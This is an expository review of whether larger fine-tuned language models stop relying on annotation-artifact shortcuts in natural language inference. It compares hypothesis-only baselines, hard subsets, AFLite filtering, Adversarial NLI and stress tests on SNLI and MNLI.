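# How the choice of test changes the answer on whether larger language models drop inference shortcuts

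## The inference task, its shortcuts and the claim about scale

In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must answer entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. Language models reach about 90% accuracy on the standard datasets, but part of that score comes from shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the label without being a reason for it. Whether larger models drop these shortcuts depends on the test. RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) appears to have largely dropped them on HANS, a test set of pairs whose hypotheses reuse the words of their premises. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, measured its accuracy there at 82%, while four BERT models of under 42 million parameters scored 50% to 52%, roughly chance. But Li,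 Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, took pairs on which RoBERTa-large was 90.9% accurate and inserted "may" into the premise so that the right answer became neutral, and accuracy fell to 15.1%. Doubtful labels explain at most part of that fall, since expert annotators agreed with 76% of the labels in a sample of such label-changing edits.

### How crowd workers wrote the data

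*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the labels with a caption and three hypotheses from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The caption, which serves as the premise, is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock", because one woman and two men make three. It is neutral towards "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", which may well be true, but the caption gives no motive. It contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", because selling means taking money.

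Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built SNLI by showing photo captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Using captions solved an old problem in the task by making it natural to assume that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. The dataset has 570,152 pairs, including 10,000 for development and another 10,000 for testing.

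The Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI) was built the same way but with more varied premises. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) takes its premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 report. In all, 387 workers wrote and checked 433,000 pairs. Only five genres appear in the training data, so the test material has a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the other five.

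The SNLI and MNLI teams both checked their labels. Four more workers labelled each pair in about a tenth of SNLI, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. Agreement in MNLI was about as high, so the individual labels are mostly right. But wording can reveal a label even when the label is correct, and this was likely here because workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence. Gururangan and colleagues conjecture that workers who had to write false captions quickly, for one photo after another, settled on a few devices that nearly always worked. The data fit this explanation well.

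They also point to the SNLI instructions, which illustrated the task with "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. Workers could copy the generic nouns, purpose clause and incompatible activity from these examples.

### The cues that the writing left behind

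Correlations of this kind between wording and label are known as annotation artifacts. To find the words involved, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word in the hypotheses and each label, or class:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

The numerator is how often the word and class occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. If they are independent, the PMI is zero. With three classes of nearly equal size, the highest possible PMI is log 3, about 1.10 in natural logarithms, for a word that occurs in only one class.

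Their words include "nobody", for contradiction, and "outdoors", for entailment. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report in *HypoNLI* that 99.7% of SNLI training hypotheses with "Nobody" are labelled contradiction, and 78.8% of those with "outdoors" are labelled entailment. These percentages give PMIs of about 1.10 and 0.86.

Rare words can reach the maximum PMI by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts before computing it. A word seen ten times, always in contradictions, then has a count of 110 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, and its PMI drops to about 0.06. A word seen a thousand times, only in contradictions, keeps a PMI above 0.9.

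Their lists, together with some counts of length and overlap, give five cues that recur in nearly all later work:

- **Negation goes with contradiction.** "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are the strong words. Some cues for the same label contain no negation at all: "sleeping" rules out almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" is a handy false replacement for the many dogs.
- **Purpose and cause clauses go with neutral**, since a motive is an easy thing to add that the premise does not settle. Modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite" do the same job.
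- **Generic nouns go with entailment.** "Animal" replaces "dog", "instrument" replaces "guitar", and "some" or "at least" replaces an exact number.
- **Length separates neutral from entailment.** The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. In MNLI the effect is weaker.
- **Word overlap goes with entailment.** In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others.

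Among the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, the most common appears in only 3.2% of contradictions, so a model has to learn many such artifacts to benefit from them.

Overlap differs from the other four shortcuts because it depends on the premise, so a test designed around a classifier that reads only the hypothesis will not isolate it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI in which all the hypothesis words come from the premise and the label is entailment, against 261 in which the label is something else. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can handle them by learning one more shortcut and still keep the overlap rule. A model that follows the overlap rule will wrongly predict that "The actor was paid by the judge"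 entails "The actor paid the judge".

### How far the hypothesis alone will go

Gururangan and colleagues then measured how well the cues together predict the label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses and their labels, without ever showing it a premise. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Other teams obtained nearly the same figures.

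| Classifier | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText, Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| fastText, Liu and colleagues | 67.2 | 53.7 | 52.5 |
| Recurrent network, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

The recurrent network comes from *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, which tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets. The classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request. Poliak and colleagues acknowledge that some of this success could be legitimate, because people can also use world knowledge to judge certain sentences without context. That defence is hard to apply to cues such as the word "nobody"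 or sentence length.

The cues also work on some other datasets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on several datasets, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.85 on SNLI, about 0.63 on MNLI and, more surprisingly, 0.63 on SICK, whose pairs were generated by rules rather than written by workers to fit a label. It scored 0.51 on JOCI, which has machine-generated hypotheses. A model trained on SNLI can therefore still use artifacts to improve its score on MNLI, so good transfer between the two is weak evidence of inference.

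Dataset builders still run the hypothesis-only check, now with modern models, and the choice of model affects what they can find. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two models of 27 billion parameters scored between 21% and 29% from the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and takes this as a sign that simple artifacts are absent. That inference is only safe if the models had been able to learn the patterns in the dataset. Training a model on partial input is a more demanding check. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cites a classifier built on Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, that reached 83% on the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA-v2 after training on the answer choices without the questions.

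All these accuracies describe datasets. They prove that a shortcut is available, and leave open whether a model that reads both sentences takes it.

### Fine-tuning, size and pretraining data

Most of the evidence concerns fine-tuned models, which are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in or continue raw text. In fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer that gives one score per label and train the whole network on premise–hypothesis pairs, usually for three or four passes over the data. A model pretrained on raw text alone can learn to link "nobody" with contradiction only during fine-tuning, because its pretraining data doesn't include the labels. Pretraining affects what else the model can learn from the same pairs.

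Pretraining has a large effect on MNLI performance. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained the same BERT network on MNLI and got 84.5% with pretraining and 67.9% without it.

"Scale" can mean more parameters or more pretraining text, and the two often grow together. Tu and colleagues chose models that partly separate them. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million, but both were trained on the same 16 gigabytes of text, so a difference in their results is mostly due to size. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on about 160 gigabytes. Comparing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base therefore comes close to isolating the effect of more data, although RoBERTa's developers also changed the training procedure.

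Three more model families recur in this literature. DeBERTa, from Microsoft, resembles BERT but represents a word's content and its position separately. T5, from Google, treats every task as generating output text from input text, and its models range from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. OPT, from Meta, is a family of models that predict the next word, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Researchers can also use next-word models as prompted models, which receive the task in their input, with or without examples, and need no NLI training. The older datasets are also used to test prompted models. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, evaluates large language models on the SNLI and MNLI development sets.

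### Two claims about larger models

If scale removes shortcuts, then among models fine-tuned on the same sentence pairs, a larger model should rely less on the cue and more on the relation between the sentences. As models grow, accuracy should rise fastest on pairs where the cue suggests the wrong label, until it matches accuracy on pairs where the cue helps. Adding a cue should not change the answer if the meaning stays the same, but a change in meaning should, even if the cue remains. These predictions should also hold for cues that nobody had in mind when choosing the model.

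"Shortcuts persist" is the claim that larger models score higher without dropping the shortcuts. They draw more correct inferences, some of which happen to help on the special tests, but when they can't work out an inference they still rely on the cue, as smaller models do. On this view, errors on the special tests fall at roughly the same rate as errors in general, the remaining errors tend towards the label that the cue suggests, and a new test can reveal the same failure again.

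One set of results can be made to serve both. In-domain accuracy is accuracy on the ordinary test set of the training dataset, and the gap is that figure minus accuracy on the special test. From BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, Tu and colleagues saw MNLI accuracy rise from 84.5% to 89.1% and HANS accuracy from 62.5% to 77.1%. The gap shrank from 22 points to 12, which sounds like a shortcut on its way out. Counted as errors, though, MNLI mistakes fell by 30% and HANS mistakes by 39%, and that is much closer to general improvement. (HANS has two labels and MNLI three, so the comparison is rough.)

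In their next experiment, they removed the non-entailment pairs with the highest word overlap from the training data. Most of the pretrained models then dropped to near chance on HANS, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. Scale seems to have helped these models learn from a few counterexamples, but they still needed those examples.

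There is also direct evidence that smaller models, at least, fall back on shortcuts. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, picked the training pairs on which the models had little confidence, and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. Accuracy on entailment pairs rose by 18.2 points for BERT and 11.9 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on contradictions fell by 28.9 and 8.4. Although the damage was random, both models shifted towards answering "entailment", perhaps because some word overlap survived. The shift was smaller in RoBERTa, which was trained on more text, but Bhargava and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on the large versions of either model.

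Another test is to clean the training data, since a model that ignores artifacts should gain little from their removal. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports average gains of 2.30 points for RoBERTa-base, 1.23 for RoBERTa-large and 1.13 for ALBERT-xxlarge, a BERT variant that shares parameters between layers. The gains shrink with model size but remain above zero.

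Failures in older models don't, on their own, show that newer models fail too. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, sampled ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference and found that none examined a model released after summer 2019 and that half looked only at BERT. He notes that on a commonsense test about pronouns, BERT scores slightly below chance and DeBERTa scores 96%. This is a good reason to compare the same old and new models across several tests before concluding that larger models do or don't drop inference shortcuts.

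Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of test. A hard subset consists of the ordinary test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier labels wrongly. A stress test applies one kind of change or construction to many pairs, such as appending a phrase that contains a negation word. A contrast set adds slightly edited versions of a test item, most of which have a different correct label. In a counterfactually revised pair, a person has changed the premise or the hypothesis just enough to make a different label correct.

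## Hard subsets selected with a premise-blind classifier

A hard subset is part of the ordinary test set, so it needs no new sentences or labels. Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only fastText classifier, which is 67% accurate on SNLI, on the test set. They put the pairs it classified correctly in the easy subset and the rest in the hard subset. The hard subset holds a third of the test pairs in SNLI and a little under half in MNLI.

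The models being tested don't affect how the data is split. They train on the whole dataset, including the cues, and receive a separate score for each subset. A model that always gave fastText's answer would score 100% on the easy subset and 0% on the hard one. A model that relied only on the relation between the two sentences should score about the same on both if the pairs are equally difficult in other respects, a condition that turns out to matter a lot.

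### The gap and what goes into it

Because the two subsets together make up the test set, the scores obey a simple identity. If $e$ is the accuracy of the premise-blind classifier, then

$$\text{full} = e \times \text{easy} + (1-e) \times \text{hard}$$

Gururangan and colleagues tested three networks that predate BERT: the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN). The table gives their accuracies. For DAM on SNLI, weighting the accuracies on the easy and hard subsets by subset size gives 0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 = 84.8, close to the reported 84.7.

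| Test pairs | DAM | ESIM | DIIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, easy | 92.4 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| SNLI, hard | 69.4 | 71.3 | 72.7 |
| SNLI, full | 84.7 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MNLI matched, easy | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| MNLI matched, hard | 55.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| MNLI matched, full | 72.0 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| MNLI mismatched, easy | 85.7 | 85.2 | 86.8 |
| MNLI mismatched, hard | 56.2 | 58.9 | 64.4 |
| MNLI mismatched, full | 72.1 | 73.1 | 76.5 |

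Subtracting the hard score from both sides of the identity gives

$$\text{gap} = e \times (\text{easy} - \text{hard})$$

So the gap depends on the classifier as well as the model. DAM has nearly the same gap on SNLI (15.3 points) as on matched MNLI (16.2) only because fastText is less accurate on MNLI. The difference between DAM's easy and hard scores is 23.0 points on SNLI and 29.5 on MNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models owe most of their success to the easy pairs and rely heavily on artifacts. On SNLI, success on the easy pairs is weak evidence of this reliance, because they make up two thirds of the test set and would supply most of any model's correct answers. The 23-point difference in accuracy between easy and hard pairs is better evidence. But DAM also gets 69.4% of the hard pairs right, where a model that only followed the cue would get none, so it must use the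 premise in a large share of cases. It may still use the premise poorly, because a premise-blind filter does not remove the word-overlap shortcut.

### Later models on the same pairs

Hard-subset scores rose quickly once pretrained models arrived. Liu and colleagues tested the base versions of three pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on the SNLI hard subset. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) added scores for larger models. The last column of the table below, computed from the others, gives the percentage of a model's errors that fall in the hard subset. It would be 33 if errors were spread evenly.

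| Model | Full SNLI | Hard subset | Gap | Errors in hard subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 69.4 | 15.3 | 66 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 71.3 | 14.5 | 67 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 13.8 | 67 |
| BERT-base | 90.5 | 80.3 | 10.2 | 68 |
| XLNet-base | 90.9 | 80.7 | 10.2 | 70 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.7 | 82.7 | 9.0 | 69 |
| BERT-large | 90.4 | 82.3 | 8.1 | 61 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.7 | 84.5 | 8.2 | 70 |

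From DAM to RoBERTa-large, errors fell by 52% on the full test set and 49% on the hard subset, so the hard pairs improved no faster than the rest. The gap nearly halved between those two models, which makes the shortcut seem to be disappearing, but the last column barely changed. From BERT-base to RoBERTa-base, where the main change is more pretraining text, errors fell by 13% on the full test set and 12% on the hard subset.

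BERT-large is the exception. It differs from BERT-base mostly in size, and its hard score is two points higher while its full score is unchanged, as we would expect if scale removed shortcuts. However, Nie and colleagues trained this BERT-large on SNLI, MNLI, their own adversarial pairs and a fact-checking dataset. Adding the adversarial pairs moved RoBERTa-large only from 70% to 68% in the last column, so they may not explain the difference. Scores also vary a good deal between separate training runs. Liu and colleagues retrained ESIM and got 75.2% on the hard subset, almost four points above the 2018 figure for the same architecture.

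A rough model helps to separate two things that the hard score mixes together. Suppose a system can't work out a share $u$ of the pairs. In a share $c$ of those it follows the cue, and in the rest it guesses one of the three labels at random. Then

$$1 - \text{easy} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,u(1-c), \qquad 1 - \text{hard} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,u(2+c)$$

and the difference between the easy and hard scores is simply $uc$. DAM's scores give $u$ = 34% and $c$ = 67%. For RoBERTa-large, with its easy score recovered from the identity above, they give $u$ = 17% and $c$ = 71%. On these assumptions the better model faces half as many pairs that it can't work out, and when it does face one, it follows the cue about as often as DAM did.

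The other share, $c$, can also change. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* reports a BERT-base model trained with two countermeasures against cues. The first was a mix of filtered SNLI pairs and generated pairs, chosen so that single features predicted the label less well. The second was a "product of experts", which multiplied the model's probabilities by those of a hypothesis-only classifier during training, so that the model gained little from learning to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Its hard score rose from 80.3% to 84.5%, the same as RoBERTa-large's, while its full score fell from 90.5% to 87.7%. In the rough model, $u$ stays at about 21% or 22% and $c$ drops from 69% to 23%.

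So two models can have the same hard score because one infers more and the other relies less on the cue. Only the easy score distinguishes them, at about 97% for RoBERTa-large and 89% for the debiased BERT-base. Even the debiased model may retain the cue. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used probing datasets to look for biases in debiased models and concluded that debiasing made those biases more accessible.

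Results on MNLI are similar but cover fewer models. BERT-base scores 84.1% on the matched test set and 75.9% on its hard subset. About 70% of its errors are on hard pairs, compared with 73% for DAM; if errors were spread evenly, 46% would be. Scores on "MNLI-hard" are not always comparable, because papers use two versions of it. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) uses the hard subset of the hidden test set, which researchers can score only by submitting predictions. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) rebuilt the hard subsets from the public validation sets with a new fastText classifier. On mismatched MNLI, the same kind of BERT-base model gets 77.8% on the rebuilt version and 75.8% on the hidden one, a difference as large as many that papers attribute to a better model.

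### The filter reverses the cue

If 80 of 100 test hypotheses containing the word "no" are contradictions, a premise-blind classifier that always answers "contradiction" when the word appears gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The 80 contradictions go into the easy subset, and the other 20 pairs, all neutral or entailment, go into the hard subset. A model that follows the same cue scores zero on those 20, but a model that never answers "contradiction" when "no" appears can guess between the other two labels and get half of them right on average, without reading the premises.

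The numbers are close to real ones. Liu and colleagues report that 82.7% of SNLI training hypotheses with a lower-case "no" are contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues used the same word to warn that hard pairs may still contain artifacts, because removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

One third, the score expected from random guessing, is no longer the floor, because a model can score lower by relying on the cue and higher by predicting against it. A low hard score is therefore fairly good evidence of the shortcut, especially next to a high easy score. A high hard score is harder to interpret if the training method penalised the cue, because a model that has learned to avoid the label usually paired with "no" gains points here that it would lose on the easy pairs. This is less of a worry for a model trained normally on SNLI, because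 nothing in its training rewards the reversed rule.

Liu and colleagues respond to the warning by filtering phrases such as "There are no" instead of single words such as "no". This may well keep "no" usable in a filtered training set, but it doesn't help with a test set, where the selection rule itself makes the phrases predict the wrong label.

### Stronger and stricter filters

fastText gets a pair wrong for different reasons. Sometimes the hypothesis contains a strong cue for the wrong label, and sometimes it contains hardly any cue and the classifier guesses badly. Pairs of the second sort say little about shortcuts. To get rid of them, Liu and colleagues collected patterns of up to three words, possibly with gaps, that occur in at least 50 training hypotheses and go with one label more than 80% of the time (70% in MNLI). A test pair counts as hard only if it contains such patterns and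 all of them point to a wrong label. Pairs with conflicting patterns, or with none, belong to neither subset.

On these pairs, BERT-base scores 71.2%, XLNet-base 73.6% and RoBERTa-base 75.8%, seven to nine points below their scores on the fastText subset. All three score 98% or higher on the easy subset. The same models therefore look considerably more dependent on misleading cues when those cues are selected more purely. Liu and colleagues give the sizes of the two SNLI subsets as 327 and 1,760 pairs. The hard subset must be the smaller one, because a pattern qualifies only if it usually predicts the correct label. With only 327 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the order of the three models is uncertain.

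Their experiments with smaller training sets show how few examples a model needs to pick up the cues. ESIM, trained on a random 4% of SNLI (about 22,000 pairs), scored 94.6% on the easy pairs and 48.9% on the hard ones. Training on all 550,000 pairs raised those scores to 97.6% and 68.2%, so the other 96% of the data helped mostly on the hard pairs.

Filters can also use both sentences. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied one called AFLite. It works in rounds:

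1. Fine-tune a model such as RoBERTa-large on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and use the model to turn every other pair into a vector.
2. Split the remaining pairs at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each pair a predictability score, the fraction of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove the most predictable pairs above a threshold and repeat until too few pass it.

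AFLite is attractive because researchers don't have to name the cue in advance. But the vectors also encode the premise, so the linear classifiers can label a pair correctly through either a shortcut or sound inference that RoBERTa has already done. AFLite removes the pair in both cases, so the remaining pairs are the ones that are hard for RoBERTa.

The choice of model for the vectors has a large effect. Each column in the table below gives results for systems trained and tested on a version of SNLI that AFLite filtered with a different model.

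| System | Unfiltered | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT-large | Filtered with RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Human annotators | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Changing only the filter thus moves RoBERTa's score from 79% to 63%. Smaller training sets explain little of the fall, since RoBERTa still reached 88.3% after training on 92,000 random pairs, the size of the strictest version. The number of filtering rounds also matters. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable pairs in one pass with a single model, keeping the same number of pairs, RoBERTa scored 72.1% instead of 62.6%. On MNLI, filtering with RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from about 90% to 66.2%.

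The hypothesis-only row is relevant to the reversed cue. After the strictest filtering, a classifier without the premise still gets 48.5%, well above the one third expected from guessing if the labels stayed balanced. Because it trained on filtered data, it could have learned new regularities left by the filter. A score of 63% here also isn't directly comparable to the 84.5% that RoBERTa-large gets on the fastText subset, where models train on ordinary SNLI.

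### Selecting against a particular model

A test made from one model's errors is biased against that model, even if other models are no more accurate. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 pairs wrong and share five of those errors. On a test made of the first model's ten errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%. The scores are reversed if the test is made of the second model's errors instead.

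Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 pretrained models of 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used each in turn as the AFLite filter on the validation sets of SNLI, MNLI and two commonsense datasets, then tested all 18, each trained normally on the full training data. Models that shared their pretrained base with the filter fell several places in the ranking, except the weakest, which could not fall further. No model rose in the ranking on the set it had filtered.

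Stronger filters also lowered scores overall, leaving little to compare. Most models score between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI validation set. After filtering with the large version of DeBERTa that ranked highest of the 18, no model scored above 45%, and the models no longer ranked in their original order. The weakest models did slightly better as the filters got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak filters tend to keep pairs that contradict simple heuristics, on which weak models do worse than chance, while strong filters solve those pairs and remove them. If so, a small model's apparent reliance on shortcuts depends partly on the size of the model used to filter the test.

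*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) takes selection against a model further by having people write the pairs. A worker received a passage and a target label and wrote hypotheses until the model answered wrongly or the attempts ran out. Other workers then checked the label, and only pairs that the model got wrong and that passed this check entered the test sets. The first round used BERT-large. The second and third rounds used a group of RoBERTa models, whose training data included the pairs from earlier rounds.

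| System and training data | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only, SNLI and MNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |
| RoBERTa, all data including ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only, all data including ANLI | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

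BERT's score of zero is by design, since the workers had to write pairs that this model got wrong. RoBERTa scores four points higher than BERT on MNLI. It scores 48 points higher in the first round but lower in the other two, and the main change between rounds was the model that the workers wrote against. Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in their own training runs. In the later rounds, most models scored at chance, the largest DeBERTa models scored above it, and RoBERTa-large scored markedly below it. They add that the evidence for a penalty on human-written pairs is weaker than for AFLite, because the workers wrote against only two models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large.

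The hypothesis-only rows are harder to interpret. When both are trained on all the data, RoBERTa with access to the premise beats its premise-blind version by only 2.6 points in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. This could mean that it mostly ignores the premise. Nie and colleagues think instead that the test pairs are too difficult, and they show that the training data are not at fault, since RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone reaches 86% on MNLI. A premise-blind model trained on SNLI and MNLI scores only 29% to 33%, so the cues in those datasets are of no use here. ANLI evidently has cues of its own, because a premise-blind model scores between 43% and 50% when its training includes ANLI.

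Difficulty seems to explain much of the low accuracy better than shortcuts do. An expert annotated 500 development pairs per round, and more than half in each round required outside knowledge or additional facts. A model can fail such a pair without using any shortcut, so a low ANLI score is weak evidence of shortcut use. The writers' success rate may be a better measure of general progress than the test scores, because it also counts their failed attempts to fool the model. Writers produced a verified error in 18% of their examples against BERT and in 8% to 9% against the RoBERTa models, even though the limit on attempts had risen from five to ten.

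### Wrong labels among the hard pairs

Liu and colleagues illustrate their hard subset with a premise about a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat. The hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat", and the label is entailment. The pair counts as hard because the pattern "no" points to contradiction and "his way" to neutral. But a bare-chested man may have chest hair, so neutral seems the better answer, and a model that gives it would be marked wrong.

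Selecting errors tends to select bad labels. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, followed RoBERTa-large through training and recorded its confidence in each pair, defined as the average probability that it gave to the dataset's label over $E$ passes through the data:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_E}{E}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability after the first pass and $p_E$ the probability after the last. To learn how mislabelled pairs score on this measure, the researchers flipped some labels, retrained the model and fitted a simple classifier to the confidence scores. The classifier flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 training pairs as probable errors. Two of the researchers then relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without knowing which had been flagged. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with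 4% of the unflagged pairs. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022) also found several wrong labels among the SNLI pairs that were hard for its model to learn.

AFLite has the same tendency. Phang and colleagues checked the five annotator labels for each validation pair and found that stronger filters left pairs on which annotators agreed less. They couldn't tell whether these pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The drop in human accuracy from 88.1% to 77.8% on filtered SNLI is consistent with all three explanations. By contrast, ANLI's test pairs all went through extra checks, and the expert marked only 3% to 4% of them as ambiguous or debatable.

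These studies concern pairs that are hard for full models. For the premise-blind hard subset, a rough estimate has to do. Suppose 4% of SNLI test labels are wrong, and fastText's guesses match the true label 67% of the time and each of the other two labels about 17% of the time. Then 83% of the mislabelled pairs land in the hard subset, where they make up a tenth of the total, compared with 1% of the easy subset. (The concentration would be weaker if some workers misjudged their own sentences and no one corrected the label, because the wording would then agree with the wrong label.)

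If a tenth of the hard pairs are mislabelled, they could account for most of the 15.5% that RoBERTa-large gets wrong. If every model gets all the mislabelled pairs wrong, removing them lowers the share of unsolved pairs on which DAM follows the cue from 67% to 62%, and the share for RoBERTa-large from 71% to 53%. Bad labels could therefore be hiding a moderate decline in shortcut use from DAM to RoBERTa-large. Settling this would require relabelling the roughly 3,300 hard pairs in SNLI.

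## Stress tests and template tests

A stress test isolates one kind of edit whose effect on the label is known, whereas a hard subset mixes many misleading cues. If the label stays the same and accuracy falls, the edit caused the drop. But even a short added phrase changes several things at once, so it can be unclear which property of the edit lowered accuracy.

### Six rules for making test pairs

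Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built a test suite for MNLI, described in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, that several later papers reuse. They first sorted the errors of a strong recurrent network by cause. On matched pairs, they attributed 29% of the sampled errors to word overlap and 13% to negation words. Antonyms, numbers, very long premises and bad grammar each accounted for 3% to 5%. They then wrote a rule for each of these six causes to generate test pairs.

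| Part | Rule | Correct label | Cue | Other possible causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (distraction) | Add "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis | Unchanged | New words in the hypothesis, which suggest neutral | Longer hypothesis, odd sentence |
| Negation (distraction) | Add "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis | Unchanged | "Not", which suggests contradiction | Lower overlap, longer hypothesis, odd sentence |
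| Length mismatch (distraction) | Add "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise | Unchanged | Length, with no clear link to one label | Very odd premise |
| Antonymy (competence) | Pair a sentence with a copy in which an antonym replaces one noun or adjective | Always contradiction | High overlap, which suggests entailment | Unknown word, antonym of the wrong sense |
| Numerical reasoning (competence) | Change a number, or put "more than" or "less than" before one | Any of the three, set by the rule | High overlap; "more than" and "less than", which suggest contradiction | Weak arithmetic, unfamiliar kind of text |
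| Spelling error (noise) | Swap two adjacent letters in one hypothesis word, or replace a letter with its keyboard neighbour | Unchanged | None | Unknown word |

The distraction parts use "and" to add a statement that is always true, such as "true is true", which doesn't change a sentence's meaning. Annotators' labels still matched the original ones for 91% of the word-overlap pairs they saw and 85% of the length-mismatch pairs.

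McCoy and colleagues point out that the name "word overlap" is misleading, because the added phrase lowers the overlap between the sentences. The word-overlap part tests whether low overlap makes a model less likely to answer "entailment". The phrase added in the negation part contains "not", but it also lowers overlap. A fall in accuracy on that part is therefore weak evidence that a model links "not" with contradiction, unless most of the wrong answers are "contradiction".

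The numerical part takes its premises from algebra problems. From a premise like "Tim has 350 pounds of cement", a rule makes an entailed hypothesis by changing the number and adding a comparison that makes the new sentence true, as in "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement". Swapping the two sentences gives a neutral pair, since someone with less than 750 pounds may or may not have 350. Changing only the number, or writing "more than 350", gives a contradiction. Annotators confirmed 91% of a sample of these labels.

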